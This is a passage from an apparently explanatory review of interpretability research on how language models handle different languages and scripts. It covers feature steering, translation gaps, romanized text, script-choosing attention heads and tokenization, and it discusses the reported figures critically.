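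To find the features, the researchers gave a model the same problems in a reference language (English or Spanish) and a target language such as Korean. They kept the problems that the model solved only in the reference language and recorded the most active feature at every token of its written reasoning. A feature became a candidate if it was recorded for the reference language but never for the target language. They ranked the candidates by how many solutions they appeared in and discarded the most common half, which they expected to reflect general writing habits. Of the rest, they kept those up to the 90th percentile.

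For each selected feature, they subtracted its average strength in correct Korean solutions from its average in correct reference-language solutions. They multiplied this difference by the feature's direction, added up the results, and scaled the total to get one vector. They applied this vector at layer 20 for every token the model generated, without further training. The model still processed the question as usual and mostly kept writing in the target language.

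The researchers report that this closed 25% to 33% of the gap between languages. That range fits the averages for Gemma 2 9B on the two mathematics tests. Individual results across two models and three tests ranged from 1% to 69%. Some of the large percentages come from small gaps. For example, with Spanish as the reference, Qwen2.5 7B's Korean score on a test of grade-school mathematics rose from 79.60% to 82.00%. Those six additional correct answers out of 250 closed 55% of the gap.

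The control experiments used Gemma on a harder mathematics test with 311 problems, with features selected from English. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| | Thai | Korean | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 48.23 | 49.20 | 48.23 |
| Selected features | 49.20 | 52.41 | 51.77 |
| Random features | 47.80 | 46.84 | 52.30 |
| Most common candidates | 45.98 | 45.66 | 47.91 |
| Selected features, reversed | 46.62 | 47.27 | 46.95 |

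The Korean result is encouraging because the selected features helped and the random ones hurt. In Thai, the model solved only three more problems. In Vietnamese, random features did slightly better than the selected ones, so the improvement may have little to do with reasoning features. The researchers also selected features using the benchmark's own answers, which could inflate the gains on that benchmark.

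Song and colleagues got clearer results when they suppressed the same features in English. The English score, normally 56.91%, fell by 2.9 points with the features selected for Thai, 6.8 with those for Korean and 4.8 with those for Vietnamese. Suppressing random features lowered it by less than two points each time. The selected features seem to contribute to mathematical reasoning in English, but these results don't show whether weakness in those features causes the errors in other languages.

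Of the 28 features selected for English and Korean, only three, for "of", "the" and "to", were exclusive to English. The other 25 were active in both languages, and some had a recognizable meaning, such as quantity or equality. They were usually weaker in Korean. One peaked at 63.6 in English and 28.0 in Korean. This fits the idea that Korean activates the shared features too weakly, but the selection procedure again favors that result, because it excluded any feature that was ever the most active one in the failed Korean solutions.

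Feature transfer seems more useful for a model that has partly learned a language than for one that has barely learned it. On the grade-school test, Qwen scored 95.20% in English and 15.20% in Swahili. Strengthening the English features raised the Swahili score to 19.60%, which closed 6% of the gap. The intervention acts only on the tokens that the model writes, so it will not help much if Qwen cannot understand the question in Swahili. Gemma read Swahili far better, starting from 75.60%, and the same intervention closed 26% of its smaller gap.

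### Reading a language and writing it

Translation tests can roughly separate a model's ability to read a language from its ability to write it. A model must read Kashmiri to translate it into English, and write Kashmiri to translate in the other direction. Lian and colleagues tested both directions with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial Google model. They used 204 combinations of language and script from FLORES-200, a collection of translations that Kargaran and colleagues also used for MEXA.

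Gemini returned an empty reply for 80 of the translations. Of these, 73 were from English into the other language and seven were into English. Most involved class 0 languages such as Tamasheq, Nuer and Kabiyé.

For the replies that contained text, Lian and colleagues used chrF, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short sequences of characters it has in common with a human translation. The average was 64.27 for translation into English and 43.92 for translation out of it. Here are some of the individual languages:

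| Language | Class | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welsh | 1 | 76.84 | 80.79 |
| Malayalam | 1 | 59.07 | 69.10 |
| Kashmiri (Arabic script) | 1 | 26.62 | 62.82 |
| Kikuyu | 1 | 5.62 | 53.15 |
| Kabiyé | 0 | 0.44 | 39.03 |
| Nuer | 0 | 6.65 | 21.75 |
| Mandarin (simplified) | 5 | 40.77 | 66.44 |

Kikuyu, a language of Kenya, is the most striking case. Gemini translated many Kikuyu sentences into recognizable English, but when it translated into Kikuyu, almost nothing matched the reference translations. In Nuer, which is spoken in South Sudan and Ethiopia, it did badly in both directions. Calling both languages "low-resource" hides this difference. The Kikuyu results look like a failure to use or express meaning that the model has represented, while the Nuer results may be closer to a missing representation.

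Some of the gap between the directions comes from the scoring. Translation from English into Mandarin scores lower than translation into several class 0 languages, although Gemini surely writes Mandarin much better. Chinese uses few characters per word, so a valid translation with different wording may share few character sequences with the reference. Scores for different target languages are therefore hard to compare. The "Into English" column is more consistent because every score in it comes from comparison with English text.

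Translation into English may also exaggerate how well the model understands the source language. A model fluent in English can build a plausible sentence around a few names and nouns it recognizes. The FLORES sentences originally came from English-language Wikimedia pages, so some of them might have been in Gemini's training data. The test used only ten sentences per language and a single run, so a difference of a few points is weak evidence, though Kikuyu's gap of 47 points is too large to dismiss.

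Gemini's weights are not public, so this experiment gives no direct evidence about its features. The pattern would fit a model whose middle layers represent much of a Kikuyu sentence in shared features but whose late layers cannot turn those features back into Kikuyu words. That would match the weak late-layer features in the transcoder study of small models. Testing this would require an open model with the same imbalance.

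### Training text or ancestry

The obvious explanation for a model doing badly in Kikuyu is that it was trained on little Kikuyu text. Another is that Kikuyu belongs to a family whose grammar and vocabulary are far from those of the languages the model handles best. These explanations are hard to separate because the amount of available text varies so much between language families.

Lian and colleagues compared resource class, language family and script as predictors of the translation scores. In a separate analysis for each, they measured the share of variation in scores that lies between groups (η², from 0 to 1). For translation from English, η² was 0.412 for class, 0.409 for family and 0.174 for script. For translation into English, it was 0.381 for class, 0.515 for family and 0.125 for script. Class and family were highly significant in both directions, while script was not significant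 in either.

Family looks at least as important as class in these figures, partly because there are more families than classes. η² tends to rise with the number of groups, even if the groups are random. Its expected value by chance is (k − 1)/(n − 1) for k groups and n languages, which is about 0.03 for the six classes and 0.10 for about 20 families. Allowing for this, class is the better predictor when Gemini translates out of English, but family still seems to do better when it translates into English.

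Analyzing language family and resource class separately also cannot show how much family affects scores beyond the effect of class. Indo-European includes German and French, whereas the three Nilotic languages in the test are Nuer, Dinka and Luo, so a difference in scores between these families largely reflects how much text is available. Comparisons within a family provide the most useful evidence because they hold ancestry at least partly constant. Lian and colleagues found that scores generally rose with resource class within both Indo-European and Afro-Asiatic.

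Family may still matter among languages of the same class. Friulian and Sardinian, both in class 1 and closely related to the well-documented Italian, scored 61.78 and 63.26 from English. Ewe and Ganda, also in class 1, scored 36.73 and 42.86. They belong to the Atlantic-Congo family, where most languages have little text. Cross-lingual transfer could explain the difference, with Italian text helping the model learn Friulian. Ancestry would then matter because it determines how much related text there is. But scores also vary widely among class 1 languages within the Atlantic-Congo family, where Kinyarwanda scored 59.06 and Kikuyu 5.62. The classes are also coarse, since they put Welsh and Kikuyu together.

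The result for script is weak evidence because many scripts serve only one or two of the languages in the test, which gave the analysis little power to find an effect. Lian and colleagues also note that script is heavily confounded with resources. Results for languages that appear in two scripts suggest that script does have an effect. Translation from English into Minangkabau, an Indonesian language, scored 62.69 in Latin script and 8.12 in Arabic script. If Gemini answered in Latin script both times, the low score would show a preference for that script rather than an inability to write the other. Translation into English, where that could not happen, produced much closer scores of 71.41 from Latin script and 61.44 from Arabic script.

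Puzzles offer another way to reduce the role of training text. The same researchers built a test, also called LOBSTER, from 96 International Linguistics Olympiad problems. A contestant sees a few sentences in an unfamiliar language with translations, works out the rules, and uses them to translate new sentences. Each problem contains everything needed to solve it, so a model should not need to know the language beforehand.

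Scores still varied by language family. In *Language Unalignability*, Hsieh and Lian (2026) cite average scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro of 0.64 on Turkic languages, 0.55 on Indo-European, 0.34 on Australian and 0.29 on Papuan. They see this as consistent with some languages being structurally further from those the model has learned, but acknowledge that resources may also play a part.

These averages are weak evidence for any explanation. In *LingBench++*, a system of several cooperating models scored 0.76 on Turkic problems, 0.13 on Papuan and 0.07 on Australian. The families rank in a similar order, but the gap between them differs in size. Many families have only a handful of problems, and the problems vary in difficulty, so a low score for Australian languages may partly reflect hard puzzles. Researchers could separate the effects of ancestry and difficulty by writing puzzles with the same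 structure in languages from different families, or by comparing the models with human contestants on each problem.

### Yami

Yami, also called Tao, is an endangered language of Orchid Island in Taiwan, where the Tao population is about 5,000. It belongs to the Austronesian family, along with Filipino, Malagasy and Maori. Hsieh and Lian used Yami to test whether a language's internal resemblance to its relatives can help a model learn it. They used nine models with 3.3 billion to 32 billion parameters and a training set of 24,526 pairs of Yami and Chinese texts, with about 335,000 tokens of Yami. Nearly half of the pairs contained only one or two Yami words.

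One study measured how often each neuron, rather than each SAE feature, was active in each language, then compared the languages by cosine similarity. In all nine models, the three languages most similar to Yami, out of 11 compared, were Austronesian. In Qwen3 4B, for example, Yami's similarity was 0.890 to both Malagasy and Cebuano and 0.888 to Filipino, but 0.770 to Mandarin and 0.755 to English.

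Yami's closeness to other Austronesian languages seems to reflect how little text they have more than their family relationship. When the researchers added five low-resource languages from other families, the West African languages Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa were about as close to Yami as the Austronesian languages were. Indonesian, which is Austronesian but has a lot of text, grouped with the high-resource languages. Across 16 languages, distance from Yami had a correlation of 0.879 with the logarithm of the amount of text in a large public web collection. The evidence for any remaining effect of being Austronesian was inconclusive (p = 0.100).

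The models seem to process languages with little training text in similar ways, regardless of family. This favors the amount of training text over language family as the explanation. However, the Yami text came largely from Bible translations, a dictionary and teaching materials, while the text for the other languages came from web pages, so some of the distance between Yami and English could be a difference in subject matter.

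Hsieh and Lian then tried to use Yami-specific neurons to improve translation. They identified these neurons with LAPE, a method that looks for low language entropy, and selected at most 1% of the neurons. They fine-tuned the models with LoRA, changing the neuron layers only at the selected neurons. For comparison, they trained one version with the same number of randomly selected neurons and another with no restriction. Attention could change freely in every version.

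The translations were scored from 0 to 100 with BLEU, which measures how much their word sequences overlap with those of a reference translation. With the Yami neurons, the models scored 0.29 points higher on average than with random ones. The plausible range was from 0.82 points lower to 1.24 points higher, so there was no clear advantage. The unrestricted version scored 3.75 points higher than the version with the Yami neurons and did better in all nine models.

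Another comparison gives stronger evidence for the same point. The researchers trained models on the same Yami-Chinese pairs but selected neurons specific to Russian, Vietnamese and Korean. This selection shared almost no neurons with the Yami selection, yet the Yami neurons did only 0.72 points better, again with a range that included zero. Neurons selected for Filipino or for several Austronesian languages did worse than both. However, those models had trained on Yami paired with machine-translated Filipino and were then tested on translating between Yami and Chinese, so their results don't show that related languages are harmful.

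Hsieh and Lian call this a "Representation–Intervention Gap", meaning that a pattern is visible in a model's activity but researchers cannot use it to change what the model does. They connect it to a broader theory about concepts that resist translation. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that the method for selecting neurons showed no benefit. Unrestricted changes to attention may have accounted for much of the result in every version, so the choice of neurons could make little difference. With nine models, the study could also have missed a small advantage.

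A simpler explanation, which the researchers mention as a possibility, is that LAPE may select neurons that indicate which language the text is in, and these may not be the neurons that have to change for the model to translate it better. This fits the language-feature swaps in Claude, which left the meaning of the answer intact. To translate Yami, a model has to connect Yami words to shared features for fish, boats and other concepts, and a search for neurons that are active mainly in Yami would tend to miss the shared features. An SAE could show how strongly they respond to Yami words, though 335,000 tokens is very little text for training one.

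## The same language in different scripts

Yami and English differ in words, grammar and amount of training text. A language with two scripts allows a cleaner test because the words and grammar stay the same. Serbian speakers write in either Latin or Cyrillic letters, and Hindi speakers often type in Latin letters instead of the usual Devanagari. If a model's features respond to meaning, most of them should stay active when only the letters change.

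Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether the same text activates the same features in different scripts. Karne found that a Serbian sentence activates many of the same features in Cyrillic and Latin script. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues found that text in its native script and the same text in Latin letters activate almost entirely different "language-associated units". The results differ mostly because the researchers counted different features.

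### Serbian in Latin and Cyrillic

Karne put together 30 sets of English sentences, each containing an original, a rewording and an unrelated sentence. Google Translate turned them into Serbian in Cyrillic script, and a fixed letter-by-letter conversion produced the Latin versions. The wording is therefore identical in both scripts, but the tokens are completely different. The number of tokens differs by only one or two on average.

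Across five Gemma 3 models, a rewording in the same script had an average overlap of 0.54, slightly below the 0.58 for the same sentence in the other script. Karne concludes that changing the script alters the features less than changing the words does. The results for each model size, averaged here over the two scripts or the two directions, show when that is true:

| | 270M | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
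|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence, other script | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Rewording, same script | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Rewording, other script | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Unrelated, same script | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Unrelated, other script | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

The conclusion holds for the three larger models. In the smallest model, changing the script did more damage than rewording the text, and in the 1B model the two did about equal damage.

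The last two rows give an estimate of how many features respond to the script itself. If a model had features that were active on all Cyrillic text, two unrelated Cyrillic sentences would share them, but a Cyrillic sentence and a Latin one would not. In the 270M model, unrelated sentences overlap more within a script (0.48) than across scripts (0.42). If every sentence had 50 active features, the difference would be about three features in the 270M model and less than one in the 27B model.

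The 27B model still represents the two versions of a sentence somewhat differently. Each version activates 50 features, so an overlap of 0.65 means they share about 39 and each has about 11 that the other lacks. Hardly any of those 11 can be general script features, so most must depend on the particular sentence. Some probably respond to specific tokens. Others may represent meaning but only just pass the threshold in one script and miss it in the other.

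Overlap with a rewording in the other script hardly changes with model size. Karne suggests that two effects cancel out, because larger models match the scripts better but are also more sensitive to word choice. The table supports this. From the smallest model to the largest, the overlap between rewordings in the same script fell from 0.61 to 0.50, while the further drop from also changing the script shrank from 0.12 to 0.03. This row also makes memorization a less likely explanation for the overlap, since a model might have seen a common sentence in both scripts but is unlikely to have seen one wording in Latin letters alongside a different wording in Cyrillic.

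Serbian is an unusually favorable case, however. Its two alphabets correspond almost letter for letter, and people use both every day, so a model trained on Serbian has probably seen plenty of each. Most languages that people sometimes romanize have much more text in one script than the other.

### Romanized text and language-associated units

Verma and colleagues studied 11 languages, nine of which normally use a non-Latin script (Hindi, Marathi, Bengali, Urdu, Russian, Bulgarian, Japanese, Chinese and Korean). They used the program ICU to convert translated sentences from FLORES+, an extension of FLORES-200, into Latin letters, making one version with accents and similar marks and one without. Most of the experiments used Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, with checks on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

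Verma and colleagues used LAPE (language activation probability entropy) to look for neurons and SAE features that are active mainly in one language or a few. Hsieh and Lian also used LAPE to find Yami neurons. LAPE is language entropy computed from the fraction of each language's tokens on which a neuron or feature is active, without scaling the result to between 0 and 1. Verma and colleagues kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, out of those that were active on an unusually large fraction of tokens in at least one language. An SAE feature had to be active on at least 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the sentences of at least one language.

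They ran this selection separately on the native and romanized text, then measured the Jaccard overlap between the two lists. The overlap was typically below 0.3, averaging about 0.11 in Llama 3.2 1B and 0.25 in Llama 3 8B. Just removing the accents from romanized text also changed much of the list. When the researchers shuffled the words in each sentence without changing the script, the overlap stayed at about 0.60.

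Different input tokens cannot fully explain this, because the separation continued deeper in the model. In Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap between lists of neurons peaked at only about 0.3, around layer 9 of 16, and the overlap between lists of SAE features stayed low throughout. Verma and colleagues conclude that models process different scripts in separate internal "subspaces", even when they understand both.

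### What each study counted

The 98% rule explains most of the conflict with Karne's results. To be listed, an SAE feature had to be active in at least 978 of the 997 FLORES+ sentences in some language. This excludes a feature for drought, which is active only in sentences about drought, and leaves features for things like Devanagari letters and very common Hindi word endings. Unsurprisingly, these features stay inactive when the letters are Latin.

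Karne counted every active feature, and general script features seem to be a small part of that total. A model could replace all its general script features when the script changes and still keep most of its features for meaning. Karne would then find high overlap and Verma and colleagues would find low overlap, without contradicting each other.

Running the selection separately on each script could also lower the overlap, because a unit's entropy depends on the other languages in the comparison. Suppose a neuron is active on 40% of Hindi tokens and 1% of tokens in each of the other ten languages. Its entropy is 0.96. After romanization, it is still active on 40% of Hindi tokens, but now also on 40% of Urdu tokens, since everyday Hindi and Urdu share much of their grammar and vocabulary. Its entropy rises to 1.17, which could be enough to remove it from the list even though its response to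 Hindi has not changed. A more direct test would select the units once, on native text, and then check whether they are still active on the romanized version.

Verma and colleagues also found almost no overlap between the units for romanized languages and the units for English. They take this to mean that romanized text does not become more like English inside the model. But Spanish also had almost no overlap with English on this measure, although it uses the same alphabet and shares many features with English in other studies. The method selects units that distinguish languages, so the units for any two languages will nearly always have little overlap. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether romanized Hindi and English activate the same features for meaning.

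Karne's measurement also has a weakness, because it uses only the last token of each sentence. If the sentences ended in a full stop, that token would be the same in both scripts. Karne does not report how they ended, but describes the two scripts as sharing no tokens, which would rule out a common full stop if literally true. A full stop couldn't explain why matching sentences scored 0.58 and unrelated ones 0.28, because both kinds would have it. But a feature for Cyrillic letters may well be inactive on a punctuation mark, and then the estimate of less than one script feature in 50 would be too low. Repeating the measurement at the last letter of the last word would settle this.

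### Can the models read romanized text?

A model that cannot understand romanized Hindi would have few reasons to activate the same features as for Hindi in Devanagari. To rule this out, Verma and colleagues had the models translate both versions into English. They scored the results with BERTScore, which uses a separate language model to compare the meaning of a translation with that of a human one. The scores seem to be on a scale where unrelated sentences get about 0. Here are six of the languages, with the native-script score first and the romanized one second:

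| | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.68 → 0.42 | 0.73 → 0.52 | 0.75 → 0.67 | 0.76 → 0.72 |
| Bulgarian | 0.66 → 0.36 | 0.74 → 0.46 | 0.77 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.69 |
| Hindi | 0.58 → 0.14 | 0.69 → 0.22 | 0.72 → 0.42 | 0.76 → 0.53 |
| Urdu | 0.47 → 0.07 | 0.60 → 0.10 | 0.68 → 0.19 | 0.73 → 0.32 |
| Chinese | 0.60 → 0.12 | 0.68 → 0.12 | 0.69 → 0.29 | 0.72 → 0.33 |
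| Korean | 0.53 → 0.08 | 0.64 → 0.10 | 0.68 → 0.14 | 0.71 → 0.20 |

Verma and colleagues see these scores as evidence that the larger models have learned to understand romanized text. That is fair for Russian and mostly fair for Bulgarian, but too generous for the other languages. Gemma 2 9B, the best of the four models, lost 30% of its score in Hindi and 56% in Urdu. Llama 3 8B lost 42% and 72%. Llama 3.2 1B, which provides most of the paper's main results, lost 76% and 85%, so it could barely read romanized Hindi or Urdu. Low overlap in those cases may only reflect a failure to understand the text.

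Verma and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from Russian. Gemma 2 9B translated romanized Russian almost as well as Cyrillic, but they report that its language-associated units for the two versions had little in common. This supports the claim that a model can understand both scripts while using different units of this kind for each. The finding does not cover features for meaning, which their method leaves out.

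Some of the difficulty probably comes from the conversion. Hindi speakers usually write the word for flower as "phool" in Latin letters, while a converter that follows the spelling strictly gives something like "phūla". Urdu normally leaves out short vowels, so a letter-by-letter conversion leaves them out too. *Happiness is Sharing a Vocabulary* (2025) distinguishes three things that two languages can gain from script conversion: shared characters, shared tokens, and similar spellings for words that sound alike. A string like "phūla" has the Latin characters but probably isn't split into the tokens that the model has learned from real romanized Hindi.

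Romanized text also seems to be scarce in large training collections. Romanized Russian and romanized Telugu have some of the smallest values in a table of languages in *ATLAS* (2025), a study of multilingual training, apparently because there is so little text in either. Yet Gemma and Llama do better on romanized Russian than on any other romanized language in the test. Perhaps a model needs little romanized training text when the romanization is regular and keeps the vowels, or perhaps it learns a lot from the Russian names and loanwords in English text.

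Performance on romanized text improved greatly with model size, and the overlap between units rose from 0.11 to 0.25 in the Llama models. Karne found a change in the same direction in Serbian. Two Llama models of different generations are not enough to establish a trend, but they give reason to doubt that the separation is a fixed property of these models. Counting all the active features on Russian sentences in both scripts, with unrelated sentences as a baseline, would be the clearest way to resolve the remaining disagreement.

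### Moving a concept from one script to another

Activation patching gives better evidence about meaning, because it tests what a vector causes. *RomanLens* (Saji, Husain and colleagues, 2025) uses it on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, with words romanized by IndicXlit, a system trained to produce the spellings that speakers actually use.

Suppose one prompt is to translate the Hindi word for elephant into Italian, and another is to translate the Malayalam word for sun into Italian. The researchers copied the vector at the last token of the Hindi word into the same position in the Malayalam prompt, at one layer and every later layer. If the vector carries the concept of an elephant, the model should answer the second prompt with the Italian word for elephant. They ran this test with the Hindi word in Devanagari and then in Latin letters, and compared how likely the model was to give the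 copied concept. They repeated the test with the average vector from several Indian languages.

The two versions had nearly the same effect. Saji and colleagues measured the difference with KL divergence, which for two sets of probabilities p and q is

D = p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/q₂) + …

The divergence is 0 when the two sets are identical, and it stayed below 0.01 in both tests. For scale, a yes-or-no outcome with a probability of 0.70 in one case and 0.64 in the other gives a divergence of 0.008. So any difference between the scripts must be small.

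Verma and colleagues found little overlap between the units for native and romanized text in this same base model. Both results make sense if the units that identify Hindi in Devanagari change with the script, while the part of the vector that stands for an elephant stays much the same. But the patching experiment used simple, common words, and each prompt contained five worked examples, which may have helped the model recognize the romanized language. The experiment also used more natural spellings than ICU produces. A full sentence of machine-romanized Urdu is a much harder test, and the translation scores suggest that the model would often fail it.

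### Latin letters on the way to other scripts

A model also seems to use Latin letters internally when it writes in a non-Latin script. Saji and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama-2 7B as it translated the French "porte" into Hindi. The answer is दरवाज़ा, or "darwaza" in Latin letters. Between layers 20 and 29, the highest-scoring tokens included pieces of the romanized word, such as "aza", before Devanagari characters replaced them. The researchers call this latent romanization.

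To measure how common this is, they counted the steps at which some piece of the romanized answer had a probability above 0.1 in the last ten layers of each model. They found such pieces in six of the seven languages. The exception was Chinese, whose characters mostly stand for words or parts of words rather than sounds. In Gemma 2 9B, romanized pieces appeared in at most about 1% of cases at the first token of a word, but in up to about 20% at the last.

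These figures are too low to support the idea that a model always spells a word in Latin letters first. They may also include accidental matches, because a single letter can count as a piece of the romanized word. Saji and colleagues discarded words whose romanized pieces overlapped with pieces of the English translation, which removes one source of error. Checking for pieces of an unrelated romanized word would show how many matches happen by chance.

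Still, the effect appears even when neither the original word nor the answer is in Latin script. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) had models convert Malayalam words into Devanagari, Arabic, Telugu, Cyrillic and Greek letters. When Llama-2 13B converted the Malayalam word for tiger, "kaduva", into Devanagari, the romanized pieces "ka", "adu" and "va" appeared in the later layers before the correct characters did. Romanized pieces were more frequent in this task than in translation, which makes sense because the task depends on a word's sound rather than its meaning.

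The researchers suggest that Latin letters work as a bridge between scripts, much as pronunciation does for someone transliterating a word. A more cautious reading is that the model represents the word's sounds, and the logit lens displays them in Latin letters because those tokens are the closest match in the vocabulary. Logit lens results are consistent with both explanations, just as they were consistent with Llama-2 working in either concepts or English. Gurgurov and colleagues treat these results as evidence of what can be decoded, rather than of what causes the output. One could test whether the model depends on the romanized signal by removing it and checking whether the model can still spell the word.

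### How a model chooses the script of its answer

Gurgurov and colleagues found clearer causal evidence about the choice of script. They first compared the vectors for 900 sentences each in Hindi and Arabic with those for romanized versions of the same sentences. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vectors for the two scripts grew less similar in the later layers, and a simple classifier's accuracy at telling them apart rose from near chance to near perfect.

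The early layers probably do contain information about the script, since the two versions start from different tokens. Martins and Dunn's classifier could identify about 200 languages from the first layer of a smaller Llama model. In the Aya-Expanse models, Gurgurov and colleagues' own classifier was accurate at most layers, which they attribute to overfitting. A safer interpretation is that information about the script is present throughout but makes up more of the vector near the end, where the model has to choose its next letters.

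The researchers then tried to control the script. At each layer, they subtracted the average vector for native-script text from the average for romanized text and scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction v. While the model wrote its answer, they added αv to the vectors at every layer, where α sets the strength of the change. A positive α pushes the output toward Latin letters, and a negative α pushes it away. When asked a question in Devanagari about managing time, the model gave sensible advice in Hindi written in Latin letters.

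A direction averaged from Hindi and Arabic also worked on many other languages, including some in Cyrillic, Greek and Thai script. Reversing it gave less consistent results, sometimes pushing Polish toward Cyrillic, French toward Arabic script and Indonesian toward Thai script. This suggests that the direction separates Latin script from all other scripts but does not specify which of them to use.

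In this wider test, Gurgurov and colleagues checked only the characters in the output, so an answer that switched from Russian to English would count as a successful change to Latin script. The success rates therefore don't prove that the language or meaning stayed the same.

To find where the model makes the choice, they looked at attention heads, the separate units that make up the attention part of each layer. They ran the same prompt in both scripts, copied the activity of one head at a time from one run to the other, and measured the change in

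m = ln(Σ eᶻ over native-script tokens) − ln(Σ eᶻ over Latin-script tokens)

Here z is the model's score for a token, so m is the log odds that the next token begins in the native script. In Llama 3.1 8B, a few late heads raised m by up to about 2 when copied from the Devanagari run into the romanized one. An increase of 2 multiplies the odds of a Devanagari token by about seven. In the other direction, the effects were no larger than about 0.3 and came from many heads.

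Copying five heads throughout the answer changed the output from Latin to Devanagari on all 70 test prompts. Copying them only for the first token worked on 36%, and copying five random heads never worked. The opposite change, from Devanagari to Latin, succeeded on 77% of prompts. Switching off the ten strongest heads changed 20% of Devanagari answers to Latin, but no Latin answers to Devanagari. Latin script seems to be the default, much as English seems to be the default language in Claude.

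The heads found using Hindi and Arabic also affected the script in Russian, Greek, Japanese and other languages, though less reliably when the change was toward Latin script. The effects were weaker in Llama 3.1 70B, possibly because the larger model spreads this function over more heads.

Speech recognition is a useful comparison because spoken input has no script. *Linear Script Representations in Speech Foundation Models Enable Zero-Shot Transliteration* (2026) includes tests on spoken Serbian, which a model can transcribe in either alphabet. Gurgurov and colleagues cite this work as evidence that speech models also represent script as a direction. If so, at least part of a model's representation of script concerns the letters it will output, not only the letters in its input.

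When Verma and colleagues switched off a set of language-associated neurons in Llama 3.2 1B, the model chose the right word but wrote part of it in the wrong script. It was continuing a Hindi text about tenants, किरायेदारों, and wrote the word as किरायedarों, which keeps the right sounds but switches to Latin letters in the middle. Switching off random neurons did not cause this kind of error.

The script seems to determine many of the features that identify a language, along with a late mechanism that selects the output letters. Features for word meaning depend much less on the script, as long as the model handles it well. When it doesn't, a change of script can lead the model to the wrong meaning.

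For example, Gurgurov and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B in Marathi for a short story. When they wrote the request in Devanagari, the script Marathi uses, the model began a story about a bird in a tree. When they wrote it in Latin letters, "Mala ek chhoti gosht sanga", the model began to describe something that needs only five or six ingredients. This is probably because गोष्ट, the Marathi word for story, becomes "gosht" in Latin letters, which is also the usual romanized spelling of गोश्त, a Hindi and Urdu word for meat. When the researchers patched the script heads to restore Devanagari, the model wrote गोश्त, so it was still writing about meat.

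## Words split into many tokens

A Serbian sentence has nearly the same number of tokens in Latin and Cyrillic letters, so comparing the two versions is a fair test of the effect of script. In most comparisons between languages, the token counts differ more. A tokenizer may encode an English word as one token but split its Arabic equivalent into five, and the model then has to combine the five before it can activate a feature for the word's meaning.

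### How a tokenizer gets its vocabulary

Many tokenizers build their vocabulary with byte-pair encoding, which starts from a list of single characters or bytes. A program finds the pair of neighboring tokens that occurs most often in a large collection of text and adds the combined pair to the list as a new token. In English, "t" and "h" would soon become "th", then "th" and "e" would become "the". The program repeats this until the list reaches a size the developers chose in advance, such as 32,000 tokens for Llama-2.

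The pairs that occur most often overall get places on this list first, whatever their language. Suppose 1% of the sentences are Arabic and the rest are English. An Arabic pair that occurs in one of every ten Arabic sentences is then rarer overall than an English pair that occurs in one of every 500 English sentences, so the English pair gets a token first. *The African Language Tax* (2026) explains that rare sequences stay split into many short pieces, down to single bytes for scripts the vocabulary barely covers. It cites a finding that the same meaning can take up to about fifteen times as many tokens in one language as in another.

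The usual measure of how finely a tokenizer cuts a language is fertility, the average number of tokens per word. For a text of N words, where t₁ is the number of tokens in the first word, t₂ the number in the second, and so on,

fertility = (t₁ + t₂ + … + t_N) / N

A very high value means that the tokenizer nearly spells words out letter by letter. *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* (2026) points out that a very low value can also be a problem, because a tokenizer that stores whole words may hide the parts those words share.

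In an example from *How well can LLMs Grade Essays in Arabic?* (2025), the English "Hello" is one token, while the Arabic مرحبا ("marhaba") is five, one for each letter. Some newer tokenizers handle Arabic better. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) compares several on the single Arabic word for "and they will recognize it". GPT-2's tokenizer, which was trained on English text, and the first LLaMA's tokenizer both split the word into eleven pieces. Llama 3.1's tokenizer uses fewer, larger pieces that carry some meaning.

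Fertility can also differ between languages that use the same number of tokens for the same content. English needs five words to express what that Arabic word means. If both languages used five tokens, fertility would be 5 for Arabic and 1 for English. Comparing tokens per sentence on translated text is fairer.

Fertility also doesn't measure where the cuts fall. *Morphemes Without Borders* (2026) compares the cuts of several tokenizers with the boundaries between Arabic morphemes, the smallest parts of a word that carry meaning. GPT-4's tokenizer, with a fertility above 3, cut so often that it split words at 85% of the boundaries, but only 23% of its cuts fell on one. The other tokenizers had fertilities of about 1 to 2 but differed in how well they kept morphemes whole.

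### From pieces back to words

A model looks up one vector for "Hello", and training can build the idea of a greeting directly into that vector. It looks up five vectors for مرحبا, one for each of the letters m, r, ḥ, b and ā, and none of them can stand for a greeting because each letter also occurs in thousands of other words. Attention can combine all five letters only at the final ā, since each token takes in information only from those before it. Neurons at that position can then respond to the whole sequence and add a direction that stands for the word, but until they do, a greeting feature has little to respond to.

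Researchers call this reassembly detokenization. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the idea to work from 2022, which found neurons that responded to "Libertarian" even though the tokenizer had split it into "Libert" and "arian". *From Tokens to Words* (2024) supports the order of events in the Arabic example. It found that a layer's neurons supply a word's representation before that representation appears in the vector at the word's last token.

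The number of layers a model needs to combine tokens into a word seems to depend on how it encodes token positions. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used activation patching on Llama-2 7B and found that it assembles English words in two stages within layer 1. They found the same two stages in twelve models from eight families. The process took one to five layers in models with rotary position encoding, which builds the distance between tokens into attention, and five to ten in models that learn a separate vector for each position. The latter may need more layers because they have to learn that "Libert" followed by "arian" is the same word wherever it appears in a text.

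These figures are for English. A model could easily need more layers to recognize a word split into five single letters than one split into two large pieces, which would leave fewer layers for matching the word's meaning with other languages.

### Small models in five languages

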